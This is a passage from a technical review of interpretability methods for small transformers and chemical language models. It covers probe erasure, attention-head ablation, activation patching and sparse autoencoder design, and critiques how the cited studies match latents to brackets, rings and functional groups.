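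The random directions match the probe's in number but not in how much the hidden states vary along them, so part of the gap could arise because removing the probe's directions removes more of the signal. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, given the results of the single-direction controls, which did match the variation.

On the other two tasks, removing one direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the models hardly used what the probe read. Erasure reversed that conclusion, lowering performance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%.

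Mamba on parity was the exception, with an average drop of 46% and a standard deviation of 40 points. In one of its training runs, after 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe could read parity at that layer with an accuracy of only 0.514, almost exactly chance, but the model still solved the task with no loss of accuracy.

A property can remain in nonlinear form after erasure. In the earlier example of two rings, a linear probe can't tell whether exactly one is open. If all four combinations of open and closed rings are equally common, logistic regression scores 50%, so iterative nullspace projection would stop before removing anything, and a later layer could still compute the answer. Jiang cites later work by Ravfogel and colleagues that tried to erase nonlinear traces too. Their method blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but did not block other kinds.

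Neither Varadi and colleagues nor Jindal and Ju report an erasure test, so the evidence that models use ring state or remaining valence is weaker than the evidence that they use depth on Dyck-2.

### Removing attention heads

Both molecular studies removed attention heads instead. This tests whether the model depends on a head and requires no probe, but a head can be essential without representing the property the researcher is studying.

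Varadi and colleagues looked for attention heads that match ring digits and brackets. They measured how strongly each head attended from a closing token to the matching opening token. They then removed the head and measured how much the correct token's logit lead shrank, relative to control tokens. They also generated 10,000 molecules without the head and counted the valid ones. L1H2 means head 2 in layer 1.

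| Head removed | Linked to | Attention on the opening token | Fall in the correct token's lead | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H2 | rings | 3.3% | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| L2H7 | rings | 30.7% | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| L2H3 | branches | 49.0% | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Random heads (average of ten) | | | | 90.3% |

The intact model produces almost 100% valid molecules. Removing head L1H2 does by far the most damage, even though this head barely attends to the digit that opened the ring. A researcher who ranked heads by attention alone would have missed it.

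Varadi and colleagues call L2H7 a pointer because it finds the opening digit, and L1H2 a writer because it drives the output. But L1H2 is a layer earlier, so it can't use what L2H7 finds at the same token. They conclude that the two heads play separate roles and don't form a chain. How L1H2 gets information about open rings is still unexplained.

The evidence for L2H7 is the weakest. Removing a random head already lowers validity by about ten points, and Varadi and colleagues report only the average for the ten random heads. Without the spread, we can't tell whether 79.6% is unusual. They also left layer 0 out of the random heads, which could make the average drop look smaller if heads in that layer matter a lot.

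Jindal and Ju ran a finer test on SMolLM. They set one head's contribution to zero at one pass, generated 2,000 molecules, and repeated this for all 32 combinations of head and pass. The table gives the increase in bracket errors in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. The "bracket head" is the head that mattered most for brackets in each run, and it is not the same head in every run.

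| Head removed | 53,000 parameters | 206,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket head, pass 1 | 10 | 23 |
| Bracket head, pass 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Bracket head, pass 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Bracket head, pass 4 or later | under 2 | under 2 |
| Any other head, any pass | under 2 | under 2 |

In the larger model, ring and valence errors stayed at their usual level, so the damage was specific to brackets. Jindal and Ju conclude that the larger model matches brackets with a single head, while the smaller one uses several.

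The second half of that conclusion depends largely on one training run, in which no head of the smaller model raised bracket errors by more than 3 points at pass 1. The average across the three runs is 10 points, so the bracket heads in the other two must have raised errors by about 13 points on average. In the smaller model, bracket handling seems to be spread across heads in one run and moderately concentrated in the other two.

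### Removing one head or the whole pass

Jindal and Ju then removed all of pass 1 from the larger model. Bracket errors did not rise, and validity fell by only 0.5 points, compared with 23 points when they removed the bracket head alone. They argue from this control that the damage from removing the bracket head is specific to that head and does not reflect a general sensitivity to early changes. They also rule out the size of the removed signal as the cause, because the bracket head had the smallest output of the four heads at pass 1 in every training run.

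But removing all of pass 1 also removes what the bracket head computes there. If the model works without the whole pass, it also works without that computation, and something else must explain the 23 points.

Removing a single head may corrupt the hidden state, a possibility Jindal and Ju do not discuss. The other heads and the feed-forward network still run, but the feed-forward network would receive incomplete input and add a wrong result to the hidden state. Later passes would then build on that result. Removing the whole pass would avoid this because the pass would add nothing to the hidden state.

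The shared weights make this more plausible. Jindal and Ju do not say how they removed the pass. If they skipped the block, pass 2 would have applied the same weights to the input meant for pass 1. The bracket head would have made its usual contribution one pass late, and the model would in effect have run seven passes instead of eight. Validity hardly changes between passes 7 and 8, so we would expect a loss of about half a point. In that case, removing the pass would not have tested what happens without the bracket head's first contribution.

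A researcher could separate these explanations by replacing the head's output with its average over many strings, which disturbs the hidden state less than setting it to zero. If bracket errors then stayed low, most of the 23 points came from the disturbance. If they rose as before, the model depends on information in the head's output that is specific to each string.

### Why a single head can mislead

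Many studies of attention rely on inspecting a head rather than removing it. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined how misleading this can be on Dyck languages. They use "myopic" to describe methods that inspect one component at a time.

A two-layer transformer can provably generate correct Dyck strings of any length with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. This works because matched pairs can cancel. Inserting a matched pair into a string does not change which bracket has to close next, so the two tokens' contributions to the attention output should sum to zero. After `([]`, for example, the square brackets cancel, leaving only the opening parenthesis. If the first layer has labelled each token with its type and depth, the feed-forward network can then find the deepest bracket still open, but the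 attention pattern does not show any of this.

Models trained in the ordinary way also varied widely in their attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. The models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but few had the pattern one might expect of attention on the innermost open bracket. The average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on a test string was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

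Studying a single weight matrix can mislead in the same way. In another proof, Wen and colleagues start from a large transformer with random weights and set some of them to zero. For any weight matrix they pick, they can produce two models that compute different functions but have identical copies of that matrix, so nobody could tell the models apart from that matrix alone.

This makes the attention figures for L2H7 and L2H3 weak evidence by themselves. The ablations are stronger because they measure an effect on the output, although Varadi and colleagues ran them on only one trained model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't count against studying how the parts of a particular model work together.

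### Interventions that work through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output as predicted without using the model's normal route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a form of activation patching that copies only the value along one direction v, of length 1, from input A into input B:

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

For this to affect the output, the value along v has to differ between the inputs, and later steps have to respond to v. Makelov and colleagues point out that two unrelated parts of v can each meet one of these conditions. One part varies with the property but doesn't affect later steps. The other, a dormant pathway, can affect later steps but normally stays constant.

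Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal travels through the third unit, because the output ignores the first unit and the second is zero for every input. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for x = 5, even though the patch did not change the third unit.

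Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, so the other name is the correct ending. They trained a direction in one layer's feed-forward activations to encode the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the correct name's logit lead by 46.7%, while patching all of that layer's feed-forward activations slightly increased the lead. After they removed the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, patching reduced the lead by only 13.5%.

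Feed-forward activations are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 they have 3,072 entries, which the next matrix compresses to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Directions in the hidden state between layers kept much more of their effect after the same removal. The one that Makelov and colleagues trained there reduced the lead by 140.7% before the removal, so the wrong name usually came out ahead, and by 127.5% after it.

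In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as a normal result of how networks spread information over many units, and argue that the test for an illusion would also rule out good explanations.

Wu and colleagues' main example is the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They patch along this vector and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit seems to fail the test. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and theirs is shorter. With the correct length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction in this network,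 so the example can't settle the dispute.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such patches still matter, because several components often contribute to one answer and patching one of them need not change it.

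A dormant pathway could also explain the valence steering of Varadi and colleagues. They worked on the hidden state between layers, where the risk is lower, but adding αŵ could still move that state along a direction that real changes in valence never affect. To check, a researcher could copy in only the value along ŵ from a real string with a different valence, then copy in the whole hidden state from the same string. If copying the value along ŵ changed the bond prediction but copying the whole state hardly did, the steering would probably be working through a dormant pathway.

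## How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into latents

A linear probe can only find a property that the researcher has already named and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions from the hidden states without labels. The researcher then tries to work out what each direction represents.

For a property with known labels, such as bracket depth, a probe is usually the better tool. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations in which SAEs detected known concepts no better than simple baselines. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the hidden state it came from. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

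### Overlapping directions

A hidden state of width 64 has room for only 64 perpendicular directions. A model that needs to record more properties than that has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) credits this hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues (2022) and explains that superposition only helps if each property is rarely present, because overlapping directions interfere with one another.

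Suppose a model of width 2 represents four types of token along these directions: bracket (1, 0), ring digit (0.6, 0.8), bond symbol (−0.8, 0.6) and atom (0, −1). A ring digit with strength 2 gives the hidden state (1.2, 1.6). The dot product of this state is 2 with the ring-digit direction and 1.2 with the bracket direction, even though the token isn't a bracket.

This interference causes no errors as long as each token has only one type, because the largest dot product is always the one for the correct type. If a token could be both a bracket and a bond symbol, its hidden state would be (0.4, 1.2), and the largest dot product would wrongly indicate a ring digit.

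Narrow networks can use superposition too. *The Signs Were Always There* reproduces a small network from Elhage and colleagues, trained on properties that are rarely present. A layer of width 5 represented 16 or 17 of these properties, and a layer of width 20 represented 41 to 46.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a list of latent activations z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

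z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)

ĥ = b + Σ_i z_i d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent i has an activation z_i that varies by token and a fixed output direction d_i. The offset b lets the latents represent how a hidden state differs from a typical one. The dictionary size is the number of latents, usually several times the width of the hidden state.

With so many latents, reconstruction alone is too easy. Two latents per entry, one for positive values and one for negative values, would rebuild any hidden state perfectly and explain nothing. The SAE therefore also has to use few latents at a time, and the classic way to achieve this is to add a penalty to the loss:

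Loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The second term is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every output direction. Otherwise the SAE could halve an activation and double the length of its output direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### One hidden state, step by step

In this example, the SAE has one latent for each of the four token types, and the offset b is zero. The hidden state is (1.1, 1.7), which represents a ring digit of strength 2 with a little noise. The encoder first takes the dot product of the hidden state with each latent's direction.

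| Latent | Direction | Dot product | Activation with L1 (λ = 0.4) | Activation with the largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | (1, 0) | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring digit | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.02 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| Bond symbol | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Atom | (0, −1) | −1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Applying ReLU to the dot products would leave three latents active and give a reconstruction of (2.2, 1.7), with the first entry twice as large as it should be. The SAE has to suppress the two false activations.

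The L1 column shows the activations that minimize the loss for this hidden state, which a trained encoder can only approximate. Only the ring-digit latent is active, but its activation is 1.82 instead of 2.02. Lowering it by 0.2 raises the squared error from 0.02 to 0.06 and cuts the penalty from 0.81 to 0.73, so the total loss falls. When only one latent is active, the penalty lowers its activation by λ/2, or to zero if it would otherwise be smaller than λ/2. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to avoid L1.

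The last column keeps only the largest activation. It gives the reconstruction (1.21, 1.62) without any shrinkage.

### L1, TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues recommend TopK, a method in which the encoder keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents directly, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. On GPT-2 and GPT-4, TopK reconstructed hidden states better than an L1 SAE with the same number of active latents.

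TopK's drawback is that it gives every token the same number of active latents. The first atom of a SMILES string has no open brackets or rings to record, while an atom deep inside a branch may have several. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that TopK fits badly when some concepts take up more dimensions than others. An L1 SAE can vary the number of active latents, but each latent can only separate a concept from the rest with a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different kinds of SAE can find different concepts in the same hidden states.

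Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK in 2024 to let the number of active latents vary between tokens. It keeps the kB largest activations across a batch of B tokens. With three tokens and k = 2, it keeps six activations, perhaps one for the first token, two for the second and three for the third. Like TopK, it does not shrink the activations it keeps. After training, a fixed cutoff usually replaces the batch comparison so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

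Jindal and Ju used an L1 penalty, as did Varadi and colleagues, so the latent activations in both studies probably understate how strongly a property is present. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues used BatchTopK in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2026).

### Reconstruction error and dead latents

Reconstruction error is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Gao and colleagues divide this error by the error of always predicting the average hidden state, because reconstruction error depends on the scale of the hidden states. Explained variance is 1 minus that ratio. In the toy model, if all four token types are equally common, always predicting the average gives an error of 3.8. An SAE with an error of 0.06 on every token would explain about 98% of the variance.

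The unexplained part may still affect the model's predictions. A more direct test is to replace the hidden state with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions get. Gao and colleagues did this on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents. The reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the hidden state to zero, but GPT-4 then predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

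When Varadi and colleagues made the same replacement in their molecular model using their largest dictionary, at least 97% of generated molecules were valid at every layer. This suggests that the reconstruction preserves grammar, but it may still lose rarer chemical information that the model doesn't need to produce valid molecules.

A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. ReLU passes no training signal to an inactive latent, so one that is inactive on every token can't recover by itself. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that this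 second loss gives dead latents a training signal again.

The second loss doesn't always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found more of them in BatchTopK SAEs trained with this loss when only about 15 latents were active per input. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, so the share counted as dead depends on how long the researcher waits for a latent to fire.

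### What changes in a small model

Jindal and Ju trained a separate SAE with 512 latents for each pass of SMolLM, using 20,000 molecules. The table compares their setup with that of Varadi and colleagues, and its last row shows the number of training tokens per latent.

| | SMolLM, 53,000 parameters | SMolLM, 206,000 parameters | Varadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of hidden state | 64 | 128 | 512 |
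| Latents | 512 | 512 | 2,048 to 8,192 |
| Latents per dimension | 8 | 4 | 4 to 16 |
| Training tokens | about 770,000 | about 770,000 | 1 billion |
| Tokens per latent | about 1,500 | about 1,500 | 122,000 to 488,000 |

An SAE for a 64-wide hidden state with 512 latents has about 66,000 weights, more than the entire smaller SMolLM, and about ten latents for each of the model's 50 possible tokens. An SAE this large could do well by giving a latent to each common fragment, such as the oxygen in (=O), without finding anything the model computed.

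The small number of training tokens mainly affects rare properties. A pattern that occurs at one token in 10,000 appears about 77 times in Jindal and Ju's data and 100,000 times in Varadi and colleagues' data. Jindal and Ju acknowledge that rare features may need more data. They seem to have had enough for the common properties they studied, since going from 2,000 to 20,000 molecules either barely changed the correlations in the smaller model or strengthened them.

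The number of active latents, k, also needs to be chosen more carefully at this scale. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the hidden state. Thirty-two active latents is 4% of the width of GPT-2 small but half the width of the smaller SMolLM. Jindal and Ju don't report how many latents were active per token or how well their SAEs reconstructed the hidden states, so we can't tell whether k was close to that limit.

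More basically, it is unclear how much superposition there is to undo. SMolLM's hidden state has 64 dimensions, enough to give each of its 50 tokens its own perpendicular direction with 14 dimensions left over. But the model may also need to record positions, open rings, bonds and recent context, which could easily take more than 14.

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for superposition in one-layer transformers of width 16 to 128 that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. The SAEs reconstructed activations inside the feed-forward network, which was twice as wide as the hidden state. Yıldırım varied the dictionary size from half to four times the number of these activations, then ran each model with the reconstructions in place of the original activations. If many properties overlapped, a larger dictionary should have preserved the forecasts better.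 On average, forecasting error differed by only 0.214% between the smallest and largest dictionaries.

In the larger dictionaries, under 7% of latents were dead on most datasets, although the figure passed 60% in some of the traffic models. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but this hardly affected the forecasts. Multiplying the ten most active latents by five also had little effect on the forecasts.

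This is decent evidence that a narrow transformer can work well without much superposition, but it may not apply to SMILES. Simple linear models already do well on these forecasting tasks, so the transformers may have needed to store much less than a model that generates molecules. Running SMolLM on reconstructions from dictionaries of 32, 64, 128 and 512 latents would test this directly and take little compute.

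Balaji and colleagues trained chemical models with 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters and measured each latent's strongest correlation with a set of molecular properties. The average of these correlations rose with model size. Even their smallest model has about nine times as many parameters as the smaller SMolLM, so weak correlations in SMolLM wouldn't be surprising. Balaji and colleagues caution that a latent can correlate strongly with one of the chosen properties and still represent more than one concept.

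### A count split over several latents

A weak correlation can also come from the way an SAE divides up a count. Suppose bracket depth ranges from 0 to 3, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. An SAE has one latent for each depth, with an activation of 1 at that depth and 0 otherwise. Together, the four latents represent depth perfectly, since

depth = 0·z₀ + 1·z₁ + 2·z₂ + 3·z₃

Depth has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.887. For a latent that is active only at depth k, with probability p, the correlation with depth is

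r = √(p / (1 − p)) · (k − 0.75) / 0.887

| When the latent is active | Probability | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| Depth 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Depth 2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Depth 3 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Depth 1 or more | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The highest positive correlation among the four latents is 0.59. A latent for "depth at least 1" (last row) would reach 0.85, although it can't distinguish depth 1 from depth 3. Picking the latent with the highest correlation would therefore favor it over the four that give the exact depth.

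A modest correlation for the best single latent therefore doesn't show that a model represents depth poorly. Jindal and Ju's highest correlation for bracket depth was 0.64 in the smaller SMolLM, where a linear probe read depth with over 98% accuracy. They don't state whether they ignored the sign of the correlation. In the example, ignoring the sign would raise the highest value among the four latents from 0.59 to 0.85.

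### Counts along a curve

Something close to this example occurs in a real model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, although a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the averages. A relative of an SAE, trained on several layers together, had ten latents that divided the curve between them. For instance, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at a time, and their relative strengths gave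 the position in between.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses this curve. Within the six dimensions, they replaced the average hidden state for the true count with the average for another count, and this changed where the model broke the line.

They argue that a curve is a good compromise for a long count. Giving each of 150 values its own perpendicular direction would take up too many dimensions, while a single straight line would make it hard to tell the values apart. Bracket depth takes far fewer values, so a small model could use a line, a curve or separate directions. Jiang found that depth stayed readable after one direction was removed, which would fit a curve but also several copies of the same line.

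An L1 penalty can lead an SAE to split a curve among many latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents each covered a shorter arc. This could leave fewer latents for rarer properties. In an extreme simulation, a single curved property used so many of the SAE's 100 million latents that the SAE found only 3 million properties. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real models.

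In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial hidden states of width 128 with dictionaries of 512 latents, the same sizes as in the larger SMolLM. The data mixed circles, spheres, helices and other shapes. With about four active latents per input, a small fixed group of latents could cover each shape. With more active latents, the SAE spread each shape over many partly redundant latents. They found similar spreading in Llama-3.1-8B with five types of SAE. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

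Changing a single latent can push a hidden state off the curve altogether, so it is risky to interpret or steer with one latent at a time. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of latents instead. Similar output directions were a poor guide to which latents belong together. A better guide was which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other, as the four depth latents do.

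With exact labels for depth, a researcher can skip that search and plot each latent's average activation at every depth. Latents that peak at different depths are candidates for a group. Fitting a linear readout to the group on one set of molecules and testing it on another shows how much of the depth count the latents encode together. That readout is a probe, so like any other probe it needs baselines from token counts and untrained networks.

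## Matching latents to brackets, rings and functional groups in chemical models

Researchers name an SAE's latents by comparing each latent's activation at every token with a label, such as "this token is a bracket" or "this atom belongs to an amide". Studies of chemical models have mostly used three scores for this comparison, and each can be high for a latent that represents something other than the labeled feature.

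### Correlation with a label

Jindal and Ju used the correlation between a latent's activation z_j and a property y:

r_j = cov(z_j, y) / (σ_z σ_y)

The table gives the highest r_j among the 512 latents across all eight passes of SMolLM, and the pass where it occurred.

| Property | 53,000 parameters | Pass | 206,000 parameters | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token is a bracket | 0.97 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
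| Token is a ring digit | 0.99 | 3 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Token is an atom | 0.84 | 2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 0.64 | 2 and 8 | 0.55 | 4 |
| Ring state | 0.64 | 5 | 0.75 | 4 |

The first three properties depend only on the current token, which the model receives as input. The scores of 0.97 and 0.99 confirm that an SAE can isolate a type of token, but SMolLM didn't have to compute anything for that.

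The larger model may have a lower bracket score because separate latents fire on opening and closing brackets. If 15% of tokens are brackets, split evenly between opening and closing, a latent that fires on every opening bracket and nothing else has a correlation of only 0.68 with "token is a bracket".

Depth and ring state are more interesting because they depend on earlier tokens. Their correlations could be modest only because several latents share the count, as in the earlier example with one latent per depth. But they could also be inflated by latents that only identify the current token. In paracetamol, a latent that fires only on opening brackets has a correlation of 0.57 with bracket depth, because both of the molecule's branches are short. A latent that fires only on lower-case c has a correlation of 0.47 with whether the ring is open. Jindal and Ju report no comparison with single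 tokens, so part of the 0.55 to 0.75 may come from such latents. Correlating each of the 50 possible tokens with depth and ring state would provide that comparison in minutes.

The table only weakly supports Jindal and Ju's view that brackets come before rings in these latents, as they do in their probes. In the larger model, bracket depth and ring state both peak at pass 4. In the smaller one, ring state peaks at pass 5, but depth peaks both before and after that, reaching 0.63 at pass 2, dipping to 0.49 and returning to 0.64 at pass 8. Each pass has its own SAE, so the best depth latents at passes 2 and 8 may not represent the same thing. The peaks also come from a single training run, and a latent's peak varies by up to two passes between runs.

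### Contrast inside and outside a fragment

Varadi and colleagues looked for latents that represent chemical fragments, such as amides and nitriles. They found the fragments with SMARTS, a query language for substructures. The SMARTS pattern C(=O)N, for instance, matches a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to a nitrogen. For each molecule that contains the fragment, they scored a latent by

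WSD = (μ_in − μ_out) / (σ + ε) · √(p(1 − p))

where μ_in and μ_out are its average activations on tokens inside and outside the fragment, σ is the standard deviation over all the molecule's tokens, p is the share of tokens inside the fragment, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Apart from ε, this is the correlation within one string between the latent and a label that is 1 inside the fragment and 0 outside. Using only one string at a time is a weakness. Suppose the amide in paracetamol covers the three tokens C, O and N. A latent that fires only on amide nitrogens scores 0.54, and so does one that fires on any nitrogen, because paracetamol has only one nitrogen. Molecules without an amide would distinguish the two latents, but p is zero for those molecules, so they are left out of the score.

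Varadi and colleagues compared the best SAE latent at layer 3 with the best axis from a random rotation of the hidden state's axes and the best direction from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. The table shows eight of their 31 fragments.

| Fragment | Best SAE latent | Best random direction | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|---|
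| Chlorine on an aromatic ring | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nitrile | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fluorine on an aromatic ring | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Carboxylic acid | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Benzene | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Amide | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Isopropyl | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ketone | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The SAE scores higher on 25 of the 31 fragments. Its highest scores are for fragments with a distinctive token, such as Cl, F or the triple bond in a nitrile. Fluorine on an aromatic ring and fluorine elsewhere both score 0.42, and a single latent that fires on any fluorine could produce both scores. By inspection, Varadi and colleagues found a more specific latent that fires on aromatic fluorines and only weakly on others. Another latent fires almost exclusively on the second nitrogen of a urea group, N–C(=O)–N, which completes the group.

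The six fragments where the SAE loses are amide, isopropyl, ketone, tert-butyl, piperidine and pyrimidine. Random directions do surprisingly well on amides, exactly matching PCA. The cause may be the start of the string. Canonical SMILES often begins with CC(C), an isopropyl group, or with CC(=O), the start of many amides and ketones. If the hidden state at the first token were unusually large, nearly every rotated direction would have a spike there. A spike on the first token of a four-token fragment in a 38-token string scores 0.48. Repeating the comparison without the first token would test this explanation.

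The original entries of the hidden state score 0.00 on every fragment. A random rotation should not raise the score from 0.00 to 0.49, so the 0.00 looks like a mistake, and the random directions are the safer baseline.

### F1 against a library of patterns

In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied MolFormer, an encoder with hidden states of width 768. They trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 latents at five of its layers and compared the latents with a library of about 5,000 SMARTS patterns.

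They treated each latent as a yes-or-no detector that fires when its activation passes a threshold. Precision is the share of its firings that fall on the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern's atoms on which it fires. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike the within-string contrast, F1 counts false alarms in every molecule, but it depends heavily on how common the pattern is. A latent that fires on every atom has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of atoms that match, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Eight of paracetamol's 11 non-hydrogen atoms are carbons, so this latent would have an F1 of 0.84 as a carbon detector.

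For patterns that cover several atoms, Kenneth and colleagues counted a match towards recall only if the latent fired on all the atoms. A latent that fires on only one atom in every nitro group would therefore have zero recall for the whole group. This strict rule may partly explain why they found no clear trend across layers for latents that match whole groups.

They did find many latents for atoms in a particular setting, especially at layers 6 and 9. One latent responds to C=O, another to C–N and a third to C–O. An amide activates the C=O and C–N latents, and a carboxylic acid activates the C=O and C–O latents, so the model does not seem to need a separate latent for each group.

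In a search for the single best latent, all three latents would score as mediocre amide detectors. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, instead matches each concept to a small group of latents. The method picks the best latent, removes what that latent accounts for, and then adds whichever latent best covers the remainder. It checks the group on pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. A similar pair for molecules would be acetamide, CC(=O)N, and acetic acid, CC(=O)O. Replacing acetamide with acetic acid should turn the C–N latent off and the C–O latent on, and leave the C=O latent unchanged.

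### The best of thousands of latents

The highest score among many latents is inflated because some latents will match a label by chance. For n independent examples, the correlations of unrelated latents scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the highest of 512 is usually about three standard deviations above zero. With 100 molecules, the highest would be about 0.30. With the 20,000 strings that Jindal and Ju used, it would be about 0.02 even if each string counts as a single example, so chance can't explain their score of 0.64.

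Chance matches are much more likely for rare labels. Suppose one molecule in a sample of 1,000 contains a nitrate group, and an SAE has 6,144 latents that each fire on one randomly chosen molecule. About six of them will fire on the molecule with the nitrate, each with an F1 of 1.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE of this size. Their model, SMI-TED, compresses a whole molecule into one vector with 768 entries, or neurons, and can decode the vector back into SMILES. For 14 functional groups, they compared the best latent with the best neuron, using the highest F1 in any of five test folds. The last column of the table below gives the F1 of always answering yes, calculated from each group's frequency in the training data.

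| Functional group | Share of molecules | Best latent | Best neuron | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Chloride | 21.3% | 0.802 | 0.533 | 0.351 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Cyanamide | 0.1% | 0.667 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

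Cohen and colleagues emphasize the rare groups, where the gap between latents and neurons is largest. The evidence from hydroxyl and chloride is more convincing, because these groups are common enough that luck should matter little. For the rarest groups, scores such as 0.667 suggest that the best fold contained only a few positive examples, since one correct detection and one false alarm would give exactly that score. There are also eight times as many latents as neurons, so the latents have more chances to match by luck.

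The most striking latent that Cohen and colleagues report fires strongly on three compounds, all of which act on the same three opioid receptors. They found it by listing the biological targets shared by all the molecules that strongly activated each latent, then picking the latent with the longest list. Three molecules are more likely to share many targets than 300 are, so this method favors latents that rarely fire. Two of the three compounds are also close structural relatives. The latent may still represent something pharmacological, but evidence for that would require it to fire on new opioid compounds.

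The standard way to guard against chance matches is to choose the latent on one set of molecules and score it on another. Kenneth and colleagues kept only matches with an F1 of at least 0.5 on both a first set of 250,000 molecules and a second set of the same size. A latent that fired on one nitrate by luck would almost certainly score below 0.5 on the second set.

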